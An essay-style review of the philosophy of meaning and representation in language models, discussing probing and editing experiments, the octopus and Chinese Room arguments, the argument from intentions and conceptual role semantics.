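Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already run an experiment of this kind on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. Using one part of the network, their probe identified the subject's number correctly 91% of the time when the network later predicted the right verb form, but only 65% of the time when it predicted the wrong one. The difference was already present at the subject, before the misleading noun appeared. In the sentences that ended in an error,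 the probe's accuracy fell below chance after the misleading noun, as we would expect if the network had picked up that noun's number instead.

The researchers then paused the network just after the subject, nudged its activations so that the probe's reading moved closer to the correct grammatical number, and let it continue. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences with the same grammar, where word associations were no help, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The nudge barely changed the network's predictions for the other words.

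These are good results, though the correction removed only about a third of the errors on ordinary sentences and a sixth of those on nonsense sentences. The remaining errors may have had other causes, or the correction may have been too weak. The two experiments also used different networks, both much smaller than current models, so they don't provide complete evidence about any single model. Millière and Buckner nevertheless think that evidence from both probes and interventions supports the conclusion that language models represent syntactic features.

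### Flies, bees and being wrong

Talk of correcting a "wrong" value assumes that we know what the state represents. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to explain why this is a problem. Flies cause a state in the frog's nervous system that makes the frog snap, and occasionally a bee causes the same state. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents *fly or bee*, so we can't say that the frog mistook the bee for a fly, as we would like to.

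The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it arises for any theory that tries to get content from correlation alone. Making the correlation stricter doesn't help. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. A state can't carry false information on this definition, so Dretske had to say that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of a learning period, and that it can misrepresent things only after that.

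Landau and Keren (2026) describe a related difficulty in *The Concept of Representation in ML*: every cause has its own causes. When someone sees a dog, the dog causes a pattern of light, which causes an image on the retina, which causes activity in the brain. We can't tell from correlation which of these the brain activity is about. A language model's state for Poland has a similarly long chain of causes, which includes the token "Poland", the sentences in the corpus, the people who wrote them, and the country.

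The disjunction problem also affects the agreement example. The "plural" state occurs when the subject is plural, and sometimes when a singular subject stands near a plural noun. A sceptic could say that the state means "plural subject, or singular subject with a plural noun nearby". On that reading the state is always correct, and the error occurs later, when the network produces the verb. The probe's results can't rule this reading out, because researchers picked the labels used to train it. We need an independent reason to think that the state is *supposed* to track the number of the subject. Most naturalistic theories base that reason on the state's function, the job for which evolution, learning or training selected it. Millière and Buckner say that without such a theory, we can't tell a representation from a mere link in a causal chain.

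Harding avoids the question by taking the task as given. If the task is to choose the right verb, a state is incorrect when it leads the rest of the system to treat a singular subject as plural. This makes representation relative to a task that researchers choose. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for practical purposes but argues that a general theory of representation should avoid it. The paper also drops the requirement that a state be able to misrepresent. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither explains anything on its own, so misrepresentation need not be a criterion for detecting representations.

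That reply is reasonable if the question is how to detect representations. A state could pass the tests for information and use even if no one ever observed it making an error, just as a reliable thermometer could. But we still need to say what would count as an error, because until we can, we haven't said what the state is about.

### What the weights could store

The experiments on agreement all concern activations, and Goldstein and Levinstein also locate reference and truth conditions in the activations rather than the weights. This makes sense because the weights stay the same for every input, so they can't encode that the subject of a particular sentence is plural. If the weights encode anything, it must be something general, such as the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs or the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

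By a weak standard, the weights encode a fact if the model is disposed to give answers that fit it. Budding borrows a stronger standard from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described *tacit knowledge* as a middle ground between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database with the entry "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge, because it looks the entry up when it answers. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever is going on inside. A system has tacit knowledge if it has no such entry but a single internal structure is responsible for all the behaviour that the rule describes.

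Budding illustrates this with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One version might have a single mechanism that handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Another might have memorised each prompt separately. They could give exactly the same answers, but only the one with the shared mechanism has tacit knowledge of where the tower is. Davies sets three conditions:

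- The inputs and outputs must have meanings, so that we can say which of them concern the same fact.
- One component must be causally responsible for all the transitions from input to output that share a pattern of meaning. Davies calls this causal systematicity.
- The inputs that share this pattern must also have some physical property in common that engages the component.

These conditions help with an objection that W. V. Quine raised in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so Quine asked what could make one of them the set a speaker follows. Davies answers that the internal causal structure does, and we can test this by intervening. Changing the shared mechanism should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing the memorised response to one prompt should affect only that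 response.

Davies thought that the neural networks of his time would fail the condition about a shared physical property. The word "coffee" produces somewhat different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding suggests a weaker condition, that inputs with similar meanings lie close together in the model's vector space, and argues that the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, meets it. In a transformer, the embedding layer can't be enough, because its vectors belong to individual tokens and ignore context. Two differently worded sentences about the Eiffel Tower can only be brought close together in later layers. The weaker condition still seems fair if the later layers do this, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from editing.

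### Editing a fact

In the editing study that Budding discusses, Meng and colleagues (2022) first used a method called causal tracing to try to find where a model stores a fact. They corrupted the activations for a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" until the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The feed-forward networks in the middle layers turned out to be important. Meng and colleagues suggested that these networks work like a key-value store, in which the key is a vector for the subject and the value is a vector for what the model has learned about that subject.

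They then changed a value. If W is a weight matrix in the feed-forward network, k is the key for "Eiffel Tower" and v* is a value that leads to "Rome", the simplest edit that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix maps k to exactly v*. For any other input x, the output changes in proportion to k · x, so the edit also affects subjects whose keys are similar to k, but not those whose keys are at right angles to it. The published method, ROME, also accounts for the keys the layer commonly receives, to limit the damage to other facts.

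After an edit, the model gave the new answer to both the original prompt and paraphrases of it, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. We would expect roughly this if many prompts pass through one shared component. Budding regards the result as compelling but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge, since the edit missed some paraphrases and changed some unrelated answers. The result comes from GPT-J, an early model, though Budding thinks it reasonable to expect similar results from newer ones.

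The experiment is much weaker evidence about where the model stored the original fact. Budding reports that when Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits at other locations were about as effective as edits at the locations causal tracing had identified. This isn't very surprising, because every layer of a transformer adds its contribution to the same running sum, so a large enough addition towards "Rome" at one layer can outweigh whatever the other layers add towards "Paris". A successful edit therefore shows that researchers can write an association at that location, but the original may be elsewhere or spread over several layers. Budding notes that networks often have such redundancy, and that causal tracing may identify only part of the structure responsible for a fact.

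A model could also have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense without having states that refer to anything. Davies requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings, and for a language model Budding takes these from the conventional meanings of words. The shared component between them may have a meaning of its own but doesn't need one. If an edited model answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, its answer is false given what the English words mean, but whether the altered weights are wrong about the tower depends on whether anything connects them to it.

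## The view that models have form without meaning

Sceptics about meaning in language models hold that nothing connects a model's states to the Eiffel Tower or to anything else outside language. On this view, a model learns the form of language (the patterns in which words occur) but not what any of the words mean. The main arguments differ over what a model lacks: understanding, contact with things, sensitivity to meaning, or the intention to say something.

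### A room and a dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person finds the matching shapes in the books, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe and passes them back. The answers convince the people outside that they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, yet the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because a program works on symbols by their shape, which is syntax, and syntax alone never produces semantics.

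Critics replied that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books and would still not understand a word. But this exchange is about understanding, and a state can have content in a system that understands nothing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that represent edges. Some optical illusions make these neurons respond to edges that aren't there, so they can be wrong, but nobody would say they understand what an edge is. The Chinese Room argument could therefore be right about understanding and still leave open whether a model's activations are about anything.

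In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could have meanings of their own, instead of meanings that people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His example is someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word only leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of the words refer to.

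Language models use vectors instead of symbols. The position of a vector is less arbitrary than the shape of a word, because words that people use in similar ways get nearby vectors. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that vectors raise the same problem as symbols. A vector's neighbours are only more vectors, so we still need to explain how any of them comes to be about Paris or dogs.

### The octopus

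The best-known version of the sceptical argument for language models comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a set of pairs

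M ⊆ E × I

where (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. For example, "Open the window!" goes with an intent that concerns an actual window. To understand an expression is to work back from e to i. A text corpus contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on nothing else can't learn which intents go with them, however much text it gets.

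Bender and Koller illustrate this view with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O handles small talk well, because it mostly has a social purpose and doesn't depend on facts about the islands. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends something B often said after similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Later, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller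 say O would fail here, because the task requires matching words to real things.

Bender and Koller describe the messages between two speakers as a projection of the speakers' intents into linguistic forms, and call it "hopeless" to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone. Sutskever also called text a projection, but concluded that a good enough predictor recovers some of what produced it. Both sides agree that the world and its speakers shape text, but they disagree about how much a learner can infer from it.

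Bender and Koller make two claims about O, the octopus in their story, that are easy to confuse. The first is that O doesn't know what the words mean. The second is that O will sooner or later give itself away, and only this one is a prediction about behaviour.

### Five senses of "grounding"

Sceptics often say that language models aren't "grounded", but the word has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which differ in what they connect a representation to:

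| Sense of grounding | What it connects a system's representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The concept that a conversation partner is using, once the two have made sure they understand each other |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, as in a database |

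Models plainly have some of the five kinds of grounding, since their vectors stand in rich relations to one another and developers can connect a model to a database. The sceptic therefore needs to deny that models have referential grounding. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which always leaves open how the second one gets its meaning. Logical words such as "and" may be an exception.

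Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor grounding, which ties symbols to representations of how objects affect the senses and of the features that distinguish one category from another. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that we would then also have to explain how the sensory representations connect to the world. If they are right, whether a model has a body or a camera doesn't settle whether it has form without meaning.

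In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) give a version of the sceptical case that takes account of this work. They say that models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. The people who wrote the training text had already connected their words to things by perceiving them, handling them and holding one another accountable for what they said. A model exploits the patterns this left in the text. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which is different from learning that Paris is the capital of France. Even if some of its states track features of the world, they do so only through the people who wrote the text.

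Having only text can't by itself show that a language model lacks meaning, because people also know about many things only through others. Some philosophers hold that a model can inherit reference in the same way. Floridi and colleagues extend their conclusion to robots and systems that process images, because these handle digital representations and don't experience the world. But the brain also receives the world as signals, from the eyes and other senses. If relying on signals rules out meaning for robots but not for people, the difference has to be conscious experience, and the fact that a language model has only text no longer supports the argument.

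### Statistical and semantic explanations

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, asks which explanation best fits what models do. Under Titus's Functioning Criterion, a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its states help causally explain how it works and behaves. States that carry information about meaning are not enough.

The Semantic Hypothesis is that language models have some form of semantic understanding, which would require them to meet this criterion. The Statistical Hypothesis is that they are sensitive only to where words occur. People use words systematically to talk about things, so where words occur correlates with what they mean, and a system that tracks where they occur will produce text that looks meaningful. Everyone accepts this correlation. Titus argues that we should therefore prefer the Statistical Hypothesis, as the simpler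 one, unless it leaves something unexplained.

One of Titus's examples comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in word vectors from word2vec and two similar programs. The average vector of the description was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Bhatia took this as a sign that such vectors might underlie human judgments. Titus replies that the words in the description tend to occur in the same texts as "feminist", so the programs needn't be sensitive to what a feminist is.

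The statistical hypothesis seems right for word2vec. It is harder to apply to a transformer, because Titus's list of statistical properties includes the probability that a certain word comes next. A model can't look up how often each word follows a sentence that nobody has written before, so it has to compute the probabilities another way, and it might use states that track what the sentence is about. The statistical hypothesis is therefore compatible with the semantic one if "statistical" covers anything that helps to predict text. The two compete if the word means only counts of which words occur together, but the statistical hypothesis is then a poor account of how a transformer handles new sentences.

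Titus agrees that experiments on a model's internals could help. In causal abstraction analysis, researchers propose a simple causal model of how a network solves a task, look for internal states that match its variables, and change those states to see whether the output changes as predicted. Atticus Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT in 2021. Titus objects that a causal model with purely statistical variables might predict the same results, and that nobody had ruled this out. Titus also objects that the researchers had given this version of BERT extra training on hand-labelled sentences, so the result is weak evidence of what networks learn from predicting text.

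The second objection is weaker against the experiment in which replacing "Texas" with "California" inside Gemma changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, because Gemma is a general-purpose model. The first objection still applies, since we can describe the result either as reasoning from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, or as a chain of associations between three words.

### The argument from intentions

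In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye offer a short argument about outputs:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the words that language models produce have no literal meaning.

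The argument for the first premise starts from ambiguity. Suppose that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She could be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and which one seems to depend on what she has in mind. A listener might suggest that it depends instead on the most reasonable interpretation of her words. To rule this out, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita thinks she sees an animal, but the object is plainly a cricket bat, and everyone else takes her to be talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention outweighs her listeners' interpretation.

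A speaker's intentions seem to settle whom a pronoun picks out, whether "tall" means tall for a five-year-old, and whether "boot" means footwear or part of a car. More fundamentally, the same string of characters could mean different things in countless possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker to the conventions of one of them. Meaning requires conventions as well as intentions, because speakers can't make words mean whatever they like without some reason to expect their audience to understand them.

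Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, since ordinary speakers don't think about conventions when they talk. Sita, for example, has two concepts, one for each meaning of "bat". If a thought containing the animal concept causes her to speak, she already has an implicit intention to talk about the animal.

For the second premise, they argue that models have nothing like this. Text reaches a model as tokens that often don't line up with meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant. A transformer can process protein sequences or brain scans as easily as English, and it has no way to tell that its vectors stand for words. Developers train it to predict tokens "from start to finish", so any implicit beliefs it had would be about tokens. They extend this conclusion even to the word "and". They also argue that models can't borrow the reference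 of other people's words, because borrowing also requires an intention.

Chatbots are nevertheless useful, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. If an ant crawling in the sand happened to trace the sentence about the bat, Sita would read it as English while knowing that the ant had said nothing. We do the same with a chatbot. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions bats, we assume that "bats" means the animals, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. We can learn something true from the text by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

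The first premise is plausible for cases like Sita's, though it is less clear that every meaningful use of words needs an intention. The case for the second premise is weakest in its claim about vectors. "Bat" has a single vector only when it enters the model. Later layers change that vector depending on the context, as they do with "play", so the activations over "bat" should differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. If a model contains two such patterns, and one of them causes it to write "bat" followed by something about wings, this is at least similar to the causal structure that the paper counts as an implicit intention in Sita. We need experiments to find out whether models have such patterns, because we can't tell from the design of the tokeniser.

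Another possible reply in the paper's defense is that the two patterns would themselves be open to many interpretations. But this is the old question of what gives an internal state its content, and it arises for Sita's neurons too.

### What this implies for internal states

If the argument from intentions succeeds, a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, but the states that produced them may still have content. Intentions are a special kind of state, and the neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges represent something without intending anything. A model's states could likewise be about things even if the model has no intention to communicate.

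The meaning of a model's outputs more likely depends on the content of its internal states than the other way around. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a model's internal states have content and cause its outputs, the outputs get their meaning from those states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would require more than this for outputs to have meaning, but they also need claims about the model's internal states to support their second premise. We therefore can't settle whether internal states have content by arguing about outputs, because we would have to assume an answer to make the argument.

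Bender and Koller grant that a model's internal states capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but say that these states are neither the fixed meanings of expressions nor communicative intents. They give a philosophical reason for the first claim, which is that the states lack interpretations, meaning something like a way of testing them for truth against a model of the world. The second claim depends on what models can do, because the reason given is that the states aren't enough to build a coconut catapult correctly.

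### The redescription fallacy

Several of these arguments are inferences from how developers train a model to what it can contain. Millière and Buckner warn against one version, which they call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that because developers pretrain language models to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all the models do, and so they can't do anything sophisticated, such as reason. Millière and Buckner object that this overlooks post-training, which optimises models for other things, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of it. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but we wouldn't conclude that an eye does nothing except help its owner reproduce.

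Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to this when they say that models trained to predict tokens could have beliefs only about tokens. Titus is more careful, since the Functioning Criterion is about how the trained system works. But the fact that models are trained to predict text is still a large part of Titus's case for preferring the statistical explanation.

Pointing out the fallacy removes a reason to deny that models have states with content, but it does not give a reason to think they do. The training objective may also matter in a different way, because a sceptic who ties content to selected function can argue from the objective that models lack content, without claiming that they are simple or incapable.

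### What the octopus was supposed to fail at

Bender and Koller tried their bear scenario on GPT-2. Its suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

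That prediction failed quickly. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned only by predicting text, and Titus grants that it can do arithmetic and use a made-up word correctly after a single example. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models now often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their version of the story, the castaways might never notice the octopus.

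By late 2026, models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and proof-checking programs such as Lean had verified some of the proofs. Bender and Koller had argued that O, the octopus in their thought experiment, would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up a convincing conversation without learning meaning. The models could not have memorised these proofs, because nobody had written them before.

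Sceptics have two good replies. The first is that current models learn from more than text prediction. Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems trained only on form, and they allowed that other data could supply some meaning. They accepted, for example, that the tests programmers write alongside their code could teach a suitably equipped learner something about what the code does. By that standard, a model trained with feedback on whether its answers were correct isn't a counterexample. This reply is fair, but it means that the argument covers few of the models people use, and it doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic, which was learned from text prediction alone.

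The second reply is that a system that has form without meaning is most likely to succeed at proofs. Lean checks a proof entirely by its form, and hardly anyone thinks that Lean understands topology or refers to infinite-dimensional spaces. A sceptic like Searle can say that the new systems find proofs the way Lean checks them, by manipulating symbols. Success in mathematics therefore refutes predictions about what models can't do, but it doesn't show that their states refer to anything.

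Floridi and colleagues do make a prediction, which is that models will always hallucinate. For a person in situation h, they define P_human(h) as the propositions that an ideal reader could draw from reliable human writing, and P_AI(h) as the propositions that the person takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and otherwise it contains a hallucination. New proofs are awkward for this definition. If the ideal reader can draw only what people already knew, a correct and checked proof of an open problem counts as a hallucination. If the ideal reader can draw anything that follows logically from what people have written, new theorems are sound, but then learning from human text puts no obvious limit on what a model can discover.

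### A claim about what meaning is

Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows how their view could survive if its predictions failed. They considered programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that accurate translation might not require understanding either language. A sceptic can give the same reply whenever a model succeeds at a task, whether it is explaining how to build a catapult or writing a proof, and conclude that the task never required meaning.

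Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls this position axiomatic rejection and contrasts it with the "duck test" view, on which a model that behaves as if it understands does understand. *To Dissect an Octopus* defends Bender and Koller by calling their scenarios illustrative, not diagnostic. This defense is reasonable, although their appendix and their remark about "any pure LM" suggest that they also meant the scenarios as predictions. If the octopus is only an illustration, it shows what we would say about a creature that knows every pattern in English but has never come across a coconut. No benchmark result can refute the argument on that reading, but it also gives us no reason to expect a model to fail at anything.

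Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the strongest argument for the remaining claim. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on English\* would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. Nothing inside the model would distinguish the two languages, so the weights alone can't determine what the words mean.

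A defender can question whether English\* is possible. What people write depends on what the world is like, so if "coconut" meant *glacier*, people would use the word in different sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue against Bender and Koller that form and meaning are hard to separate because patterns in language reflect patterns in the world. For English\* to have the same statistics as English, the things its speakers talk about would need to be related to one another much as the things we talk about are.

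Even if English\* is possible, the example shows only that a model's internals don't fix its meanings by themselves. Many philosophers think the same about people, whose words and thoughts may depend on things outside their heads for their reference, and they don't conclude that people's thoughts are about nothing. To conclude that there is no meaning, the sceptic also has to show that nothing outside the model fixes meaning, or that only intentions or experience could.

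## Meaning as role within the system

Most of the sceptics' arguments assume that a state has no meaning unless it is tied to something outside language. Role theorists deny this because they think meaning comes from how words or internal states relate to one another.

### Two theories of meaning as role

According to conceptual role semantics, a representation gets its meaning from its role in a thinker's mental life. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, counts perception, thought and decision-making as parts of that role, along with the effects the representation would have in other circumstances. One motivation for the view comes from how students learn physics. Nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" in words a beginner already understands, because the definitions depend on one another, so students learn the terms together by using them to solve problems.

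Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes what such a role might be for a single symbol. Suppose that an arrow in a thinker's internal code joins "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" if the thinker's mind works roughly like this:

- Given "Felix is a cat", it tends to add "Felix is an animal".
- Given "Felix is not an animal", it tends to add "Felix is not a cat".
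- Given the question whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for "Felix is a cat".

Only causes and effects that matter to reasoning and decisions belong to the role. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever affects human dining but not the fact that herring may amuse penguins.

Robert Brandom's inferentialism also starts from inference, but explains it through the norms of a community. On this account, the meaning of a sentence depends on which inferences to and from it speakers treat as correct. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply the theory to language models and stress material inferences, which depend on subject matter instead of logical form. An example is the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit". Inferentialists think that this inference is good as it stands and that formal logic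 builds on such inferences, whereas a traditional logician would say that we silently add the premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa argue that the theory suits transformers, because nobody programs rules of logic into them and they pick up inferences from the way people use words.

### "Justice" and postage stamps

Bender and Koller's octopus fails because it doesn't know what "coconut" refers to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that this story assumes that reference gives words their meaning. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful but have no clear referent. We also understand phrases for things that presumably don't exist, such as "aphid-sized accordion", and for things that can't exist, such as "perpetual motion machine".

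In "Meaning without reference in large language models", Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference isn't the main part of meaning even for a term like "postage stamp". A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. We would still recognise them as stamps, because people pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. The term's meaning therefore depends on its connections to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, we knew straight away that people could use them to buy stamps.

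Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can't tell what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, important for some words but not for others.

The examples show that a word can have meaning without a referent. But "justice" may get some of its meaning from links to words that do refer, such as "judge" and "prison". A sceptic can therefore accept the point about "justice" and still deny that a network has meaning when none of its words refer to anything.

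Søgaard adopts the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, the ability to connect a word with other words, and referential competence, the ability to apply it to things. Someone who has only read about coconuts may know that they grow on palms but be unable to pick one out on a beach. The octopus has a good deal of inferential competence and no referential competence. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus is missing part of the role of "coconut", but compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O and still mean something by "water".

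### How text can carry roles

Piantadosi and Hill think text contains clues to conceptual roles because human concepts generated it, much as physicists can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite 1980 work by Packard and colleagues, who showed that a record of just one dimension is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many. If text is a projection, as both Sutskever and the sceptics say, this result shows that a projection can preserve a surprising amount, but it doesn't establish how much text preserves.

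The simplest clue is which words occur together. According to the distributional hypothesis, which Schüle traces to the linguist Zellig Harris, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose we count how often four words share a sentence with "drive", "buy" and "eat" in a small made-up corpus:

| | drive | buy | eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| truck | 12 | 5 | 0 |
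| vehicle | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| soup | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For "car" and "vehicle", u · v is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For "car" and "soup" it is 9/25 = 0.36. The vector for "truck" has length 13, so the similarity of "car" and "truck" is (48 + 15)/(5 × 13) = 0.97. The higher counts for "truck" make no difference, because the cosine does not depend on length.

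The counts group the vehicles together and separate them from soup, although they contain no information about what any word refers to. But two words can be closely associated without one implying the other. "It's a car" implies "It's a vehicle" and rules out "It's a truck", yet "car" is slightly closer to "truck" than to "vehicle". Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, whereas we can infer "It's a vehicle" from "It's a car" but not the reverse. A role theorist therefore needs evidence that models capture inferences as well as similarities.

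### Recovering entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a much more natural continuation. Which sentences occur together therefore depends partly on what they entail. In 2022 Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen used this idea to derive a test for entailment that needs only the probabilities of texts:

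E(x, y) = [log p(xy) − log p(x$)] − [log p(yy) − log p(y$)]

Here xy is sentence x followed by sentence y, and $ marks the end of a text. The first bracket measures how readily y follows x, and the second measures how readily y follows itself. Repeating a sentence adds no information. If x entails y, adding y after x is just as redundant, so the score should be about 0. It should be higher if y adds something new.

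Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, but entailed sentences got higher scores, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This reversal was stronger in models that predicted text better. For sentences about "and" and "or", the predicted direction worked better.

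The theory went wrong in assuming that writers avoid redundancy. One restaurant reviewer, for example, listed the faults of some oysters and then concluded, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." By a rough estimate, if writers always avoided redundancy, at most one sentence in 22,000 would follow from the preceding text. In six collections of real text, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. They suggest that writers often explain something first and then state the conclusion, but this account is preliminary and doesn't predict which kinds of sentence will fit the original pattern.

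These results show that models can pick up information about entailment by predicting text. But the researchers needed labelled examples to find out which way to read the score, and part of what they measured may be the habit of ending with a summary. The test also uses output probabilities, so it doesn't identify an internal state with an inferential role.

The more recent experiment that swapped "Texas" for "California" inside Gemma comes closer, because the answer changed as it should if the state were a step in an inference. But a chain of associations could also explain this. Block's example about Felix suggests a harder test. If "cat" and "animal" are merely associated, mentioning one should make the other more likely in any context. If the model has the conditional "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal", it should conclude from "Felix is not an animal" that Felix is not a cat.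 Interventions could check whether the same internal link produces both this inference and the one from "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal".

### A change anywhere changes every meaning

If a state's meaning depends on its whole role, any change to the role changes the meaning. This follows from holism, the view that a sentence's meaning depends on its place in a whole web of sentences. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of someone who accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. The sentence now supports different inferences, so its meaning seems to have changed, and the claim the person rejects is not the one they once accepted. For the same reason, two people with different beliefs could never quite disagree.

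Editing a model raises the same problem. When researchers edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they changed the role of its state for the tower. We would like to say that the model now gives a wrong answer about the same tower, but a strict holist has to say that the state means something new, and that every training step changes the model's other meanings too.

One solution is that only some inferences fix meaning. "Bachelor" would get its meaning from its link to "unmarried" but not from its link to "dislikes commitment". Quine argued that there is no clear line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Arai and Tsugawa add that a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, with nothing in the text to label one as a truth of meaning. But even if a model learns both in the same way, once trained it might rely on one link in far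 more of its inferences than the other. And as Block points out, the lack of a sharp line between bald and not bald doesn't make everyone bald, so the lack of a sharp line between inferences doesn't mean that all of them fix meaning.

Block also suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. The edited state for the tower would then mean nearly what it did before, because most of its links remain. Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are. Researchers can measure how an edit changes the relations among a model's states, but they have to decide which relations matter.

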